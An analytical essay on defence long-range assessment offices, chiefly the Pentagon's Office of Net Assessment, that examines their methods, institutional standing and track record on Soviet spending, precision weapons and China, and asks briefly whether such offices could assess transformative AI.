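# Long-range assessment offices in defence ministries, and whether they could analyse advanced AI

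## What are long-range assessment offices?

A long-range assessment office is a small government unit that studies how the world and its balance of military power may look ten to thirty years ahead. According to World Politics Review's *The National Intelligence Council Paints a Grim Future of ‘Disruption’* (2017), most policy and intelligence staff in Washington work on near-term problems because elected officials rarely look past the next election. The article names two exceptions: the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment (ONA) and the National Intelligence Council, which serves US intelligence as a whole. Britain's Ministry of Defence has a similar unit, which produces the *Global Strategic Trends* (GST) reports.

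These offices write papers that compare rival forces, describe possible futures and report on war games. A paper may go to a single cabinet member or be published online. Because the offices don't build or command anything themselves, their work matters only if someone with power reads it and acts differently as a result. An office's place in the organisation is therefore almost as important as the quality of its analysts.

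### How the work differs from its neighbours

A long-range analyst studying China's submarine fleet asks whether the contest between Chinese submarines and the American forces that hunt them is shifting over twenty years, in whose favour, and whether senior officials have noticed. This question concerns slower change and is less precise than those other specialists work on. An analyst in current intelligence reports which submarines have left port this week. A war planner works out how the United States would fight them with the ships and aircraft it already has. A forecaster estimates the probability of a specific outcome, such as a 70 per cent chance that the fleet will pass a certain size by 2035. A research funder, such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, pays engineers to build a better sensor for finding submarines.

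The UK Ministry of Defence does several of these jobs in one organisation, which now includes the GST team. *Defence Futures and Force Design (F&FD)*, the ministry's public description of that organisation, describes one branch that handles military problems up to five years out, another that writes concepts for how British forces might fight over the next 15 years, and a foresight team that covers "the coming decades".

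### Net assessment, foresight, scanning and scenarios

Net assessment compares rival powers' military strengths, weaknesses and trends over the long term. "Net" has roughly the same meaning as in accounting, where it is what remains after subtracting one column from the other. American intelligence agencies mostly study foreigners and the armed services mostly study themselves, so neither normally compares the two sides.

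The Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2009) officially defines net assessment as comparative analysis of the "military, technological, political, economic, and other factors" that govern how nations' military capabilities compare. It gives the purpose as identifying "problems and opportunities that deserve the attention of senior defense officials". This aim is modest, because it leaves others to choose any weapons or spending that might follow.

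Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions, whereas forecasting puts probabilities on outcomes. Officials at the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, argue that traditional forecasting from past trends is not enough because it "assumes the world will stay broadly the same". This criticism is less fair to forecasters who estimate the probability of sudden breaks than to those who only extrapolate from trends. Forecasts with probabilities also have the advantage that other people can score them. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 per cent chance, about seventy should happen. An office that publishes five possible futures cannot be tested this way, so critics have to ask looser questions, such as whether all five left out something important.

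Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change, such as an odd laboratory result, a rival's unexpected purchase or a technique that has suddenly become cheap. The Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) uses the definition from a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day, in which scanners look for threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". Scanning usually comes first, and the OECD's guide *Futures and Foresight* treats it as the foundation of the whole process.

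A scenario describes one way the future might go, in enough detail that a planner can test a policy against it. Scenarios come in sets, because a single one would look like a prediction. The planner tests the same policy against each scenario and looks for any in which it fails. The seventh edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, which covers the period to 2055, has five scenarios, alongside six drivers of change and 22 underlying trends. On the web page introducing the edition, the ministry warned that planners without this kind of context tend to assume a future that fits their preconceptions.

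### The Office of Net Assessment

ONA was the Pentagon's internal think tank, with a horizon of roughly 20 to 30 years. It dates from 1973. Two men ran it for nearly all of its first half-century: the Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026) has Andrew Marshall as director from November 1973 to January 2015, and James Baker, a retired Air Force colonel, from May 2015 until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the office in March 2025. (By October of that year there were reports that Hegseth had restored it at lower standing.)

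The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report, put the office's staff at about a dozen civilians and military officers and its cost at $10 million to $20 million a year. Even the higher figure was only about 0.002% of the Pentagon's $850 billion annual budget.

The office worked mainly for the Secretary of Defense, and most of what it wrote stayed secret. The political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in the New York Times, recalled that many of its products were highly classified and that some "went to only one or two consumers". Over the decades, it also ran thousands of war games, often with the armed services or outside think tanks, and took on risky research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to attempt. Its analysts could hardly publish where American forces were weakest, but the secrecy means that outsiders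 have seen only part of the work they are judging.

The office did not always keep to the distant future. It championed Air-Sea Battle, a concept for a war with China that would open with a "blinding campaign", in which stealthy bombers and submarines would knock out China's long-range surveillance radar before a larger naval assault. This was much closer to war planning than to a study of the world in 2045. Other critics complained instead that the office too often ignored the wars the Pentagon was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The office's charter gave them some support, since it assigned the director both "current and projected" capabilities.

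### The team behind Global Strategic Trends

The British unit works largely in the open, although the second edition of its report went only to a limited internal readership. Its reports describe the world about thirty years ahead. The programme has run continuously since 2001 and produced its first edition in 2003. For most of that time the team belonged to the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's think tank. *Global Strategic Trends Programme* (Norman, 2023), a set of slides from the futures team, counts 70 staff at the centre around 2016, 37 military and 33 civilian. That figure covers all three of the centre's departments: futures and strategy, and two others that wrote concepts and doctrine, the armed forces' agreed guidance on how to operate. The ministry's current description of the foresight team gives neither a headcount nor a budget.

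The centre became Defence Futures in July 2024. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures*, it was later restructured again into the present Defence Futures and Force Design, which is part of the Military Strategic Headquarters.

Norman listed GST's customers as the writers of national security strategies, defence reviews and the National Security Risk Assessment. He also said the programme should be "a tool of influence" with allies and partners, a purpose that has little to do with analysis. Publication serves that purpose well but also calls for a disclaimer, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), a short summary of the seventh edition, states that the findings do not represent official policy. Norman said the team's main technique was to "identify robust trends and project these forward", which is close to the habit that the Government Office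 for Science warns against. The five scenarios in the latest edition partly address that concern.

### The National Intelligence Council's long-range group

The National Intelligence Council dates from 1979 and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 parts of the US intelligence community. Most of its work is secret. According to the council's *Who We Are*, its senior officers coordinate assessments by the whole intelligence community, including the National Intelligence Estimates, and talk to academics, companies and civil society. The document gives no staff number or budget for the council's long-range unit, the Strategic Futures Group, which ODNI abolished in 2025.

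The group's main product was *Global Trends*, a public report that had appeared every four years since 1997 and looked about fifteen to twenty years ahead. Its timing follows the American electoral calendar. The National Intelligence Council's 2021 *Global Trends* says in its foreword that the report is meant for policymakers early in each administration, while they are still drafting their national security strategy. The group consulted people ranging from high school students in Washington to business leaders in Asia, and deliberately gave less space to near-term crises. The report carried less authority than an estimate because it gave the council's own view, not the coordinated view of the intelligence agencies.

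Even the group's parent organisation, ODNI, did not clearly distinguish forecasts from scenarios. In the *Fact Sheet* announcing the group's abolition, ODNI said the group was originally meant to be the council's "strategic and long-range forecasting arm", but the group's own members had written that their scenarios were "not intended to be predictions". Officials who expect forecasts and receive scenarios are likely to be disappointed, however good the scenarios are.

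### Why it matters who reads the paper first

The Secretary of Defense runs the Pentagon with the help of a Deputy Secretary. Since September 2025 an executive order has allowed them to use the titles Secretary and Deputy Secretary of War, though the legal names have not changed. In June 2026 there were six under secretaries below them, responsible for research, acquisition, policy, money, personnel and intelligence. Four of them had assistant secretaries, including the under secretary for policy, who had six.

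Suppose a dozen analysts work for one of those six assistant secretaries and write a paper that casts doubt on an expensive new aircraft. The assistant secretary reads it first, then the deputy under secretary, then the under secretary. Each has colleagues to keep happy and past advice to defend. Even if nobody suppresses the paper, each of them may soften a paragraph or ask for another round of comments, and the version that reaches the Secretary six months later may contain little of substance and nothing that offends anyone.

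ONA's director could skip all this because the director was a principal staff assistant, a Pentagon official who reports directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense. The status doesn't depend on the size of an official's staff. The Office of the Secretary of War also lists the chief information officer and the head of operational testing as principal staff assistants.

The director's standing came from the office's charter, Defense Directive 5111.11, which the department reissued in 2001, 2009 and 2020. The 2009 text made the director the Secretary's adviser on net assessment, with the power to issue department policy within the office's field, obtain reports and information from the rest of the department, and communicate directly with the heads of its parts. Access to information is probably the most useful of these powers, because half of the comparison in a net assessment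 concerns American forces, and the services have little reason to volunteer their own weaknesses. However, messages to the Army, Navy and Air Force had to go through the civilian secretaries who head them, and messages to commanders in the field normally went through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer.

A directive is a departmental rule that a Secretary can rewrite, but in December 2014 the U.S. Congress put the arrangement into law. Section 904 of that year's defence authorisation act requires the Secretary to "establish and maintain an independent organization" for net assessment. Its head reports to the Secretary "without intervening authority" and may send views upward without the approval of any other official in the department. The Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2020), the charter reissued that April, cites section 904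 as a basis.

Neither of the other two offices had anything like this. The Strategic Futures Group sat inside a council that works under one of ODNI's deputy directors. Marshall had 41 years to learn what Secretaries would listen to, while the head of the whole British centre, in Norman's slides, is a two-star officer on rotation who would be gone in a few years.

Direct access to the Secretary does not guarantee influence. According to the New York Times, ONA's influence often depended on the Secretary's priorities and on how well the Secretary and the director got on. Donald Rumsfeld, Secretary in the early 2000s, relied heavily on Marshall for ideas about fast wars with precision weapons and better surveillance. But an office with one important reader has few other supporters to turn to when a Secretary has no interest in its work.

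### Why advanced AI is a natural subject for them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy and on power are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Either could arrive without the other. A collection of narrower systems might transform the economy even if none of them was general, and an AGI that cost too much to run might change little for some years.

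Transformative AI is the closer fit for these offices, because they study shifts in power between states, and the industrial revolution was one of the largest such shifts on record. The subject combines technology, economics, politics and military force, as does the Pentagon's definition of net assessment. It also needs analysts who have no AI programme of their own to defend and who can assess both sides together, including unwelcome facts about their own. The timing is awkward because governments set up these offices to look further ahead than anyone else, and AGI may arrive well before the target years of their reports.

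## How is a net assessment made?

In April 1973, six months before he became director of the Pentagon's new net assessment office, Andrew Marshall wrote a memo on what a net assessment should tell a senior official. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) reproduces the memo's four questions: whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting better or worse, and what its underlying causes are. Marshall wanted "diagnosis of problems and opportunities, rather than recommended actions".

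### The steps

The analyst first chooses a contest to study, which may be regional, such as the balance between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in Central Europe, or may concern one kind of warfare, such as nuclear or naval war. *Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006) advises analysts to look for important problems that nobody is studying. Bracken, a Yale professor who had worked with practitioners of net assessment for many years, recalls a Pentagon briefing in the 1970s at which the futurist Herman Kahn said his institute had the world's experts on ending a nuclear war. Kahn told an official who challenged him that the whole department had done less work on the problem than two of his junior staff had done in a couple of days the week before.

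Analysts next describe both sides' forces and how each side plans to use them. Marshall had worked on this problem at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), he called the usual tables of troops and weapons an evasion, because they don't show what one force could do to another. In 1940, for example, Germany beat French and British forces that were about as large and well equipped as its own. An analyst therefore has to specify where the fighting would take place, how it would start and what each side could supply. Marshall liked one study that drew lines across Asia to show where the United States and China could each support the same number of units. Even near India's northern border, the line was well inside the continent, contrary to common opinion.

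This step fails if the analyst lacks half the facts. According to Bracken, RAND's analysts badly overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat in the 1950s. A few intelligence officials knew that many Soviet bombers would not reach the United States because their engines were so unreliable, but secrecy rules stopped them from telling RAND.

The analyst then traces trends over decades, because important changes can look trivial from one year to the next. Bracken gives the example of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan, which went from almost none to more than 800 in about twenty years. But extrapolating these trends is not enough. In his 1966 paper, Marshall argued that a forecast beyond four or five years depends on understanding how the rival's military bureaucracy makes decisions. American analysts tended to treat the Soviet Union as one rational planner. If a Soviet tank marshal opposed spending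 on rockets at the expense of conventional forces, they took this as his personal opinion, whereas Marshall thought he was probably speaking for the Tank Forces. RAND also ran a game in which players designed both sides' forces, and the results were always too tidy because the players scrapped obsolete weapons much faster than real defence ministries do.

After describing both sides, the analyst looks for asymmetries, the areas in which one side has an advantage or competes differently. In 1974 the US Navy compared its fleet with the Soviet one and sent the comparison to the new office. Marshall (1974), in *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment*, agreed with its general message but thought its measures "rather crude". The Navy had counted American aircraft carriers against Soviet missile ships one for one and left out submarines armed with torpedoes. On its charts, the arrival of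 a single American missile, the Harpoon, reversed the balance, and Marshall asked whether the Soviets would let that happen without responding. He suggested plotting how many tons of explosives each fleet could deliver at each distance. He also doubted that the United States would be safe with a fleet merely equal to the Soviet one, because the Americans had to use the sea, while the Soviets had the easier task of stopping them.

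Each side's view of the balance also matters, since governments act on what they believe. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, the Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and bombers, while the Soviet delegates wanted to monitor large movements of ground troops, which they thought any attack would require. Each side spent the conference trying to convert the other. Marshall thought the West should have offered a trade in which each side watched the forces it feared. Analysts use war games to reveal such differences, with a Red team playing the rival, a Blue team playing the United States and a Control team as referee. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre 1990), a contractor's review for the Pentagon, also recommends "Soviet-style analysis", in which Americans try to reason about the contest as Soviet planners would.

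Finally, the analyst names the problems and opportunities and leaves the remedy to others. One of the office's assessments, published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, comes with a list of questions about how the Pentagon could identify useful innovations, protect innovative officers and divide the work with allies. By its own account, the assessment was not typical of the office's work and had little to do with classified information.

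### The Soviet defence burden

The office's most famous analysis concerned how much of its economy the Soviet Union was spending on its armed forces. Marshall set out his argument in an Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975) paper, which he sent to Richard Kaufman of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. He began by separating two questions that people often confused: the size of a country's military effort compared with another's, and the burden it places on the country's own economy. Analysts usually express burden as military spending divided by gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the country produces in a year.

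If analysts believe that a country produces 100 units a year and spends 6 of them on its forces, they will estimate its military burden at 6 percent. An error in either number can make that estimate wrong.

| What the analysts got wrong | Military spending | National output | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| The force costs twice as much | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| The force costs twice as much and output is a quarter smaller | 12 | 75 | 16% |
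| Only the cost of the force | 16 | 100 | 16% |
| Only output | 6 | 37.5 | 16% |

An error in output alone would have to be enormous to turn 6% into 16%, but two moderate errors together are enough. (Weapons are themselves part of output, so repricing them may raise the total too. In that case the second row becomes 12 out of 106, or a little over 11%.)

Marshall mostly disputed the CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending. The agency's analysts could not rely on the published Soviet budget, so they counted the weapons and troops, worked out what many of them would cost in the United States and converted the dollars into rubles. They used a low conversion rate because they thought Soviet arms factories were unusually efficient. A warship that would cost $100 million in an American shipyard would cost the Soviet economy 50 million rubles at half a ruble to the dollar, but 100 million at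 one ruble to the dollar. At the higher rate, the same ship adds twice as much to the estimated burden.

New evidence suggested that the rate was too low. The CIA had recently studied Soviet publications on shipbuilding costs and found that the basic structure of major warships cost more than double its earlier estimate. Other intelligence suggested that total Soviet defence spending had been about double American estimates for several years, though part of that gap came from categories the CIA had left out. Marshall listed further omissions. Civilian ministries and other bodies helped to pay for a programme that prepared teenagers for military service, which had an estimated 75,000 to 100,000 instructors. Forces in East Asia cost at least 50% more than those elsewhere in the country. A recent review had found about 600,000 military personnel missing from earlier estimates. Marshall concluded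 that the burden was probably 10 to 20% of GNP, compared with 6 to 8% in past CIA studies.

Most of this correction concerned prices, so it meant that the Soviet Union was paying much more for the tanks it had, not that it had twice as many. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* separately compared the size of the two countries' efforts. It estimated that the Soviet effort in 1976 would have cost about $120 billion at American prices, a third more than the United States spent. This method tends to overstate the value of a large conscript army, because it prices poorly paid soldiers at American wages. Marshall nevertheless thought that the CIA's dollar comparisons understated the Soviet effort on balance.

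### Did the office change the CIA's estimate?

Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked for ONA, credits the office with changing the CIA's estimate. In *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, published in Foreign Affairs after Hegseth closed ONA in 2025, he wrote that the CIA had put the burden at roughly 6% and that "thanks to ONA's assessment" the estimate rose to between 16 and 18%. Declassified records confirm that the CIA raised its estimate a great deal, but they show a smaller increase and several other people also pressing for a higher figure.

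The CIA's 1978 assessment *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects* put the burden at 11 to 13%, depending on how defence is defined. A later CIA report, with figures up to 1983, put it at about 14%, twice the American share. If the agency ever adopted 16 to 18%, it did so later still. Krepinevich adds that Soviet data released after the Cold War showed an even higher burden, but he gives no figure.

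Marshall's own paper credits the CIA with the shipbuilding study and shows that the wider intelligence community was already appraising the evidence of doubled spending. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency until late 1975, told a congressional hearing that the earlier estimates had been wrong and that the Soviets had consistently spent 15% of GNP. The British government had also revised its estimate, to 11 or 12%, by July 1976, according to Hansard (1976), the record of Parliament. Not everyone had believed the low figure before these revisions. A NATO (1968) paper put the burden at about 9 or 10%.

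ONA was right that the CIA's old estimate was too low, and Marshall said so before the CIA published its new one. But his range of 10 to 20% was so wide that it covered nearly every figure anyone later proposed.

The larger disagreement was about what the burden meant for the contest. Krepinevich argues that the higher figure showed time favoured the United States, because the Soviets could not keep up such spending. CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975) had found that Soviet leaders did not act as though cost was a major factor in their military decisions. The 1978 assessment still projected that spending would keep growing into the early 1980s, even with the burden at 11 to 13%. It also found that the burden had hardly changed in ten years, so the revision had not revealed a growing strain.

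Marshall had anticipated this difficulty in a 1975 paper. He argued that the percentage was only a starting point and that the important question was which Soviet leaders felt the burden, and how heavily, since a cost to one ministry could benefit another. He admitted that until American analysts learned more about this, nobody could say persuasively whether the burden was great or small. This position is more cautious than the one Krepinevich credits to the office.

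### Competitive strategies and the B-1 bomber

A competitive strategy is a plan that uses one's lasting strengths to push a rival into costly or ineffective responses. Marshall set out the basis for the idea in a 1972 RAND report that drew on business strategy and the study of large organisations. In 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger made competitive strategies a major theme of his department, with councils, task forces and a small office to run them. When asked for examples, one of the armed services named its current budget plan.

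Andre compares the procedure to planning a chess game. Planners match an enduring American strength against an enduring Soviet weakness and work out at least three steps: an American move, the likely Soviet response and the American reply. They look at least fifteen to twenty years ahead. The aim may be to make an opponent's existing equipment obsolete, or to draw money away from the forces that most threaten the United States. For example, the United States builds a bomber that can penetrate Soviet airspace. The Soviets respond with more radars, interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles, which cannot attack the United States. The United States then improves the bomber, and the Soviets have to spend more on air defence.

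Marshall had reasons to expect that response. Balzer (2024) describes how Marshall and Joseph Loftus, a colleague at RAND, concluded that the German invasion had left the Soviets inclined to spend heavily on defending their territory against air attack. The Soviets also had a separate and powerful air defence service within their military, and such organisations tend to protect their budgets.

President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, partly because American ballistic missiles could already reach Soviet targets. According to Krepinevich, ONA argued that the bomber would encourage the Soviets to keep investing in air defence, which would cost them far more than the bombers cost the United States, and the Reagan administration revived the B-1 in 1981 partly for this reason. Krepinevich adds that American analysts later calculated that the Soviets had spent around ten times as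 much on air defence as the United States had on bombers. The calculation apparently covers bombers in general, not just the B-1. He doesn't name the analysts or say which years the calculation covers or how anyone converted rubles into dollars, the step that had caused so much trouble with the burden.

Even if the ratio is right, it does not show that the bombers caused the spending. Suppose the United States spent 10 on bombers and the Soviets spent 100 on air defence, of which they would have spent 95 anyway. The ratio of the totals is ten to one, but the bombers caused only 5 of extra Soviet spending, half of what the United States paid for them.

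There is good evidence that much of the spending would have happened anyway. In his 1966 paper, Marshall dated the Soviet emphasis on air defence to the time of Stalin, who died in 1953. According to CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), the Soviets invested about 200 million rubles that year in one long-range anti-aircraft missile system and 300 million in interceptor aircraft. They also had to defend against other aircraft, including the older American B-52 bombers. Marshall was confident that the Soviets would respond to a new bomber because of this history, which also makes it likely that they would have spent heavily without one.

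The CIA's 1978 assessment supports another of Krepinevich's claims, that the Soviets often spent more on air defence than on nuclear forces. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles, received the smallest share of investment and operating money of the five services. But the assessment also found that air defence spending grew more slowly than total defence spending between 1967 and 1977, even though the United States was developing the B-1 bomber for most of that decade.

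A supporter of the B-1 could reply that this was a reason to revive it, since the Soviets might have cut air defence further if the threat had faded. That argument is reasonable, and closer to what Krepinevich says ONA claimed, that the bomber would reinforce an existing habit. A ratio of total costs cannot test it, because the ratio does not show what the Soviets planned to spend before 1981 or how the revival changed those plans.

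### Is it a method at all?

Marshall said that in the earlier attempts he knew of to shape Soviet spending, "little staff work was done, little detailed analysis", because the payoff seemed almost self-evident to the officials involved. Weinberger wanted a more systematic process, but his initiative had essentially stopped working by the time the Reagan administration left office in January 1989.

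Critics had raised a similar complaint about net assessment from the beginning. In May 1973 Admiral Thomas Moorer, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that the concept was ill-defined and that civilians should not be making military assessments. The second objection was partly about protecting the military's own role, but the first is harder to dismiss. Skypek, who is sympathetic to the approach, notes that it has no textbooks and that people learn it mainly by apprenticeship. Marshall himself thought in 1972 that the necessary analytic methods did not yet exist, and that the most productive resource was "sustained hard intellectual effort". Two analysts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same forces and both claim to have done a proper net assessment.

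There were also rival ideas about how to make the work more rigorous. *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (Shishko, 1979), a talk by a RAND analyst, described one school that borrowed from business planning and another that relied on economics.

Bracken answers the critics by calling net assessment a "practice", neither an art like military judgement nor a science like chemistry. Business managers have no single formula either, but they can get better at accounting, marketing and planning. Similarly, an analyst can learn to take a longer view, look for asymmetries and notice when a bureaucracy is protecting itself. Bracken thinks simple tools suit these problems because nobody yet knows how the parts fit together. A complicated mathematical model may hide that uncertainty behind assumptions its builders chose for convenience. As an example of a simple tool, he cites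 an improvised two-hour study of British fighter losses in 1940, which helped persuade London not to reinforce its army in France.

The approach has also spread beyond Marshall's circle. *Net Assessment*, published on the Australian defence website The Forge, reports that Australia's 2023 Defence Strategic Review recommended net assessment for the country's strategic planning.

Bracken's reply defends simple tools and judgement well, but it is less convincing on how anyone would know whether the judgement was good. A manager who misreads the market soon sees it in the accounts, while a net assessor may have to wait twenty years for evidence, which may then be classified. Some of the work could still have clearer tests. In 1981, for example, analysts could have written down how much they expected Soviet air defence spending to rise if the United States built the B-1, and how much if it didn't.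 Later intelligence on Soviet budgets would have let them check the first forecast, and they would have had to explain any large miss.

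## How well did the Office of Net Assessment foresee disruptive technology?

Most of what outsiders know about the office's forecasts comes from people who worked for it. The fullest account is a Foreign Affairs article by Krepinevich, who was Marshall's military assistant in the early 1990s and wrote the office's best-known assessment. The original documents for some of his cases are public, and they support his account of the general direction of events more than his dates or his view of how much credit the office deserves.

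### The 1988 commission and precision weapons

The Reagan administration appointed the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Strategic Study Worth Another Look*, published the month the commission reported. Krepinevich instead credits the office with bringing together the panel of former officials and scholars, which included Henry Kissinger and Samuel Huntington. The commission's report, *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988), lists Marshall as one of six working-group chairmen. In a foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), Marshall recalled that his group looked twenty years ahead and picked out three changes for planners to watch, including a major change in warfare. Some of the commission's foresight was therefore the office's, though outsiders can't tell how much.

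The commission expected microelectronics to give conventional weapons much greater range and precision, letting them take over many missions once assigned to nuclear weapons. Its members wrote that existing technology could strike within one to three metres of a fixed target at any range. They thought the United States would need tens of thousands of such weapons and complained that the Pentagon had been moving too slowly for twenty years.

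Three years later, American stealth aircraft and precision bombs helped to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait, and Krepinevich counts this as a success for the forecast. The commission was right about where warfare was going, but it was partly describing weapons that already existed and urging the Pentagon to buy more. The United States had used guided bombs in Vietnam, and the commission itself traced stealth aircraft to decisions defence secretaries made in the 1970s. It also predicted the change too late, expecting stealth, accurate weapons and better ways of finding targets to change how armies stop an invasion only "in the years beyond 2000".

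It is hard to name a decision that followed from the report. The Pentagon was already developing most of what the commission wanted, and the Los Angeles Times pointed out that a report to a president in his last year in office starts at a disadvantage.

The commission's other forecasts are a better test of its foresight, because nobody chose them afterwards for having come true. Holmes's summary for the Heritage Foundation, *The Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy* (1988), opened with forecasts of the rise of China and Japan as military powers, the arming of lesser powers such as Iran and the loss of overseas bases.

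| What the commission thought likely or possible | What happened |
|---|---|
| China has the world's second or third largest economy by 2010 | China passed Japan in 2010 to become second |
| The Soviet Union is still a military superpower, ahead of China | It broke up in December 1991 |
| Japan may become a major military power | Japan kept its defence spending near 1% of output for decades |
| The United States may lose its bases in the Philippines and Panama | It left the Philippines in 1992 and Panama in 1999 |
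| Communist governments may spread from Nicaragua through Central America | The Sandinistas lost Nicaragua's 1990 election |

The commission's forecast about China's economy is impressive for 1988, but its error about the Soviet Union matters much more, because nearly all its advice assumed a Soviet opponent. Its members expected that the Soviet share of the world economy would probably shrink, and that economic failure might lead parts of the Soviet empire to "loosen their bonds", but they still thought it unsafe to plan on a friendlier Soviet Union.

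Krepinevich also writes that four years before the Soviet collapse (about 1987), the office concluded that Moscow was in fundamental decline and that the United States should start thinking about Beijing. But a hostile 1999 profile in The Nation, *The Man From ONA*, quotes a former Pentagon employee who remembered Marshall describing the Russians as "10 feet tall" until the very end. The employee is anonymous and Krepinevich doesn't name the document he is relying on, so neither account is strong evidence. The 1988 report is consistent with a belief that the Soviet Union was declining, but not with an expectation that it would soon cease to exist.

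### The revolution in military affairs

A revolution in military affairs is a large change in how wars are fought that comes from combining new technology with new organisation and doctrine. The office did not invent the idea, which Soviet military theorists had been discussing since the mid-1970s, as CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* recounts. They worried about American plans to link sensors, computers and long-range weapons into what they called a reconnaissance-strike complex. With such a system, an aircraft that spots a column of tanks far behind the front can pass the tanks' position to a missile battery, which fires before they move on.

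Marshall's staff noticed these writings in the late 1970s. At first they thought the United States should invest more in such systems to make the Soviets, who already seemed anxious about them, more anxious. The office asked only later whether the theorists were right. In January 1991, during the first days of the air campaign against Iraq, Marshall asked Krepinevich how they would recognise a new blitzkrieg. Armed forces had usually been surprised by such changes, and he didn't want that to happen again. Krepinevich then met panels of experts from inside and outside the Pentagon, and the office circulated his assessment in July 1992.

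Krepinevich agreed with the Soviets that a revolution had begun. He thought military capabilities might become ten or more times greater than those of the previous 10 to 20 years. He also thought forces might be able to strike an enemy's most valued targets throughout its territory at the start of a war, without first defeating its army. He compared 1992 to the early 1920s, when tanks and aircraft existed but few officers knew what to do with them, and expected the change to take another one or two decades.

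He made three caveats that his readers often forgot. He thought new technology would achieve little without new organisations and new ways of fighting. He also thought a lead could be brief or never appear. The United States and Japan both worked out how to use aircraft carriers between the world wars, so neither gained the dominance at sea that Germany had on land until 1942. Finally, he expected other countries to learn from Iraq's defeat and turn to tunnels, decoys, mobile launchers, electronic jamming and nuclear weapons.

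Much of this came true. Precision strikes became a normal part of American campaigns, and China built a similar system, as the office had warned that rivals would. Marshall wrote in 2002 that the assessment had "held up well over time".

The prediction that wars might open with a single decisive blow has held up less well. In Ukraine, both sides had satellite images, drones and precision missiles, yet fought for years along a slow-moving front and used up enormous numbers of artillery shells. But Krepinevich wrote only that the new weapons "could" push warfare in that direction, so it is hard to call him wrong.

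His tenfold gain is no easier to check, because he didn't say what he was measuring. If destroying a bridge once took 100 bombs and now takes 10, bombing is ten times as efficient, but an army that can destroy ten times as many bridges may be no closer to winning. The timetable also grew longer. One or two decades from 1992 ends in 2012 at the latest, but by 1995 Air & Space Forces Magazine was quoting a statement that the office and others were studying a revolution "over the next twenty to fifty years", which could extend to 2045.

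The assessment had readers. A memo sent with the original, Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), urged its recipient to read the four pages on what senior officials would have to decide, and offered a meeting to discuss "some of the things that you might do". In April 1994 the Army War College devoted its annual strategy conference to the subject, with help from the office, and its Strategic Studies Institute published the papers.

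Krepinevich was surprised that the first reviews were mostly favourable, because he had implied that the armed services needed fundamental reform. One likely explanation is that each service could use the assessment to argue for weapons it already wanted, without having to disband anything. The office dropped its original term, "military-technical revolution", mainly because some readers thought the revolution was just the technology, which supports this explanation.

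### Iraq

Critics say that promoters of the revolution in military affairs oversold it, and that the idea misled planners before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Donald Rumsfeld, the Defense Secretary at the time, relied on Marshall. A fairly small American-led force took Baghdad in about three weeks, but then spent years fighting insurgents who hid among civilians, planted roadside bombs and offered few targets for stealth bombers.

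The 1992 assessment gives the critics some support. Krepinevich suggested that computers and better intelligence might let analysts build a detailed profile of an enemy state, treat the state as a kind of organism, and use simulations to find the few targets whose loss would disable it. A planner who believed this could easily conclude that a small force would be enough. But a profile that shows which bunkers and power stations to hit would be of little use to anyone trying to govern the country afterwards.

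Krepinevich added that this was "easier said than done". His example was Iraq, where the United States had just discovered how little it knew about Saddam Hussein's missiles and nuclear sites. Twelve years after the Gulf War, it invaded Iraq partly over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. There were doubts inside the office too. FitzSimonds (1995), a naval intelligence officer assigned to it, questioned in an article on the revolution's challenges how well its end state would serve American interests.

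The office probably deserves a small part of the blame. It gave Rumsfeld an attractive theory of fast victory, and in more than ten years it failed to make its own warnings as famous as the theory. But Rumsfeld and President George W. Bush decided whether to invade and how many troops to send. The assessment was about how advanced armed forces would fight each other, and nothing in it required a Secretary to neglect the aftermath.

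### China

In the 1990s the office began to focus on China earlier than most of Washington, which expected trade to make the country a responsible partner. The Nation argued that Marshall was looking for a threat to replace the Soviet one. It reported that he had first tried North Korea, with a 1991 study that found Northern troops could wipe out Seoul within ten days and American forces could do little to stop them. A mid-1990s study then concluded that China would soon be able to defeat the United States in a regional war in Asia.

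In another report for the office, the RAND Corporation estimated China's military spending at about $140 billion a year. According to The Nation, this was more than twice the other high estimates and seven to eight times the commonly accepted low ones. Such gaps often come from the choice of prices, as they had with the Soviet Union, but an estimate this far above the others needed a very good explanation.

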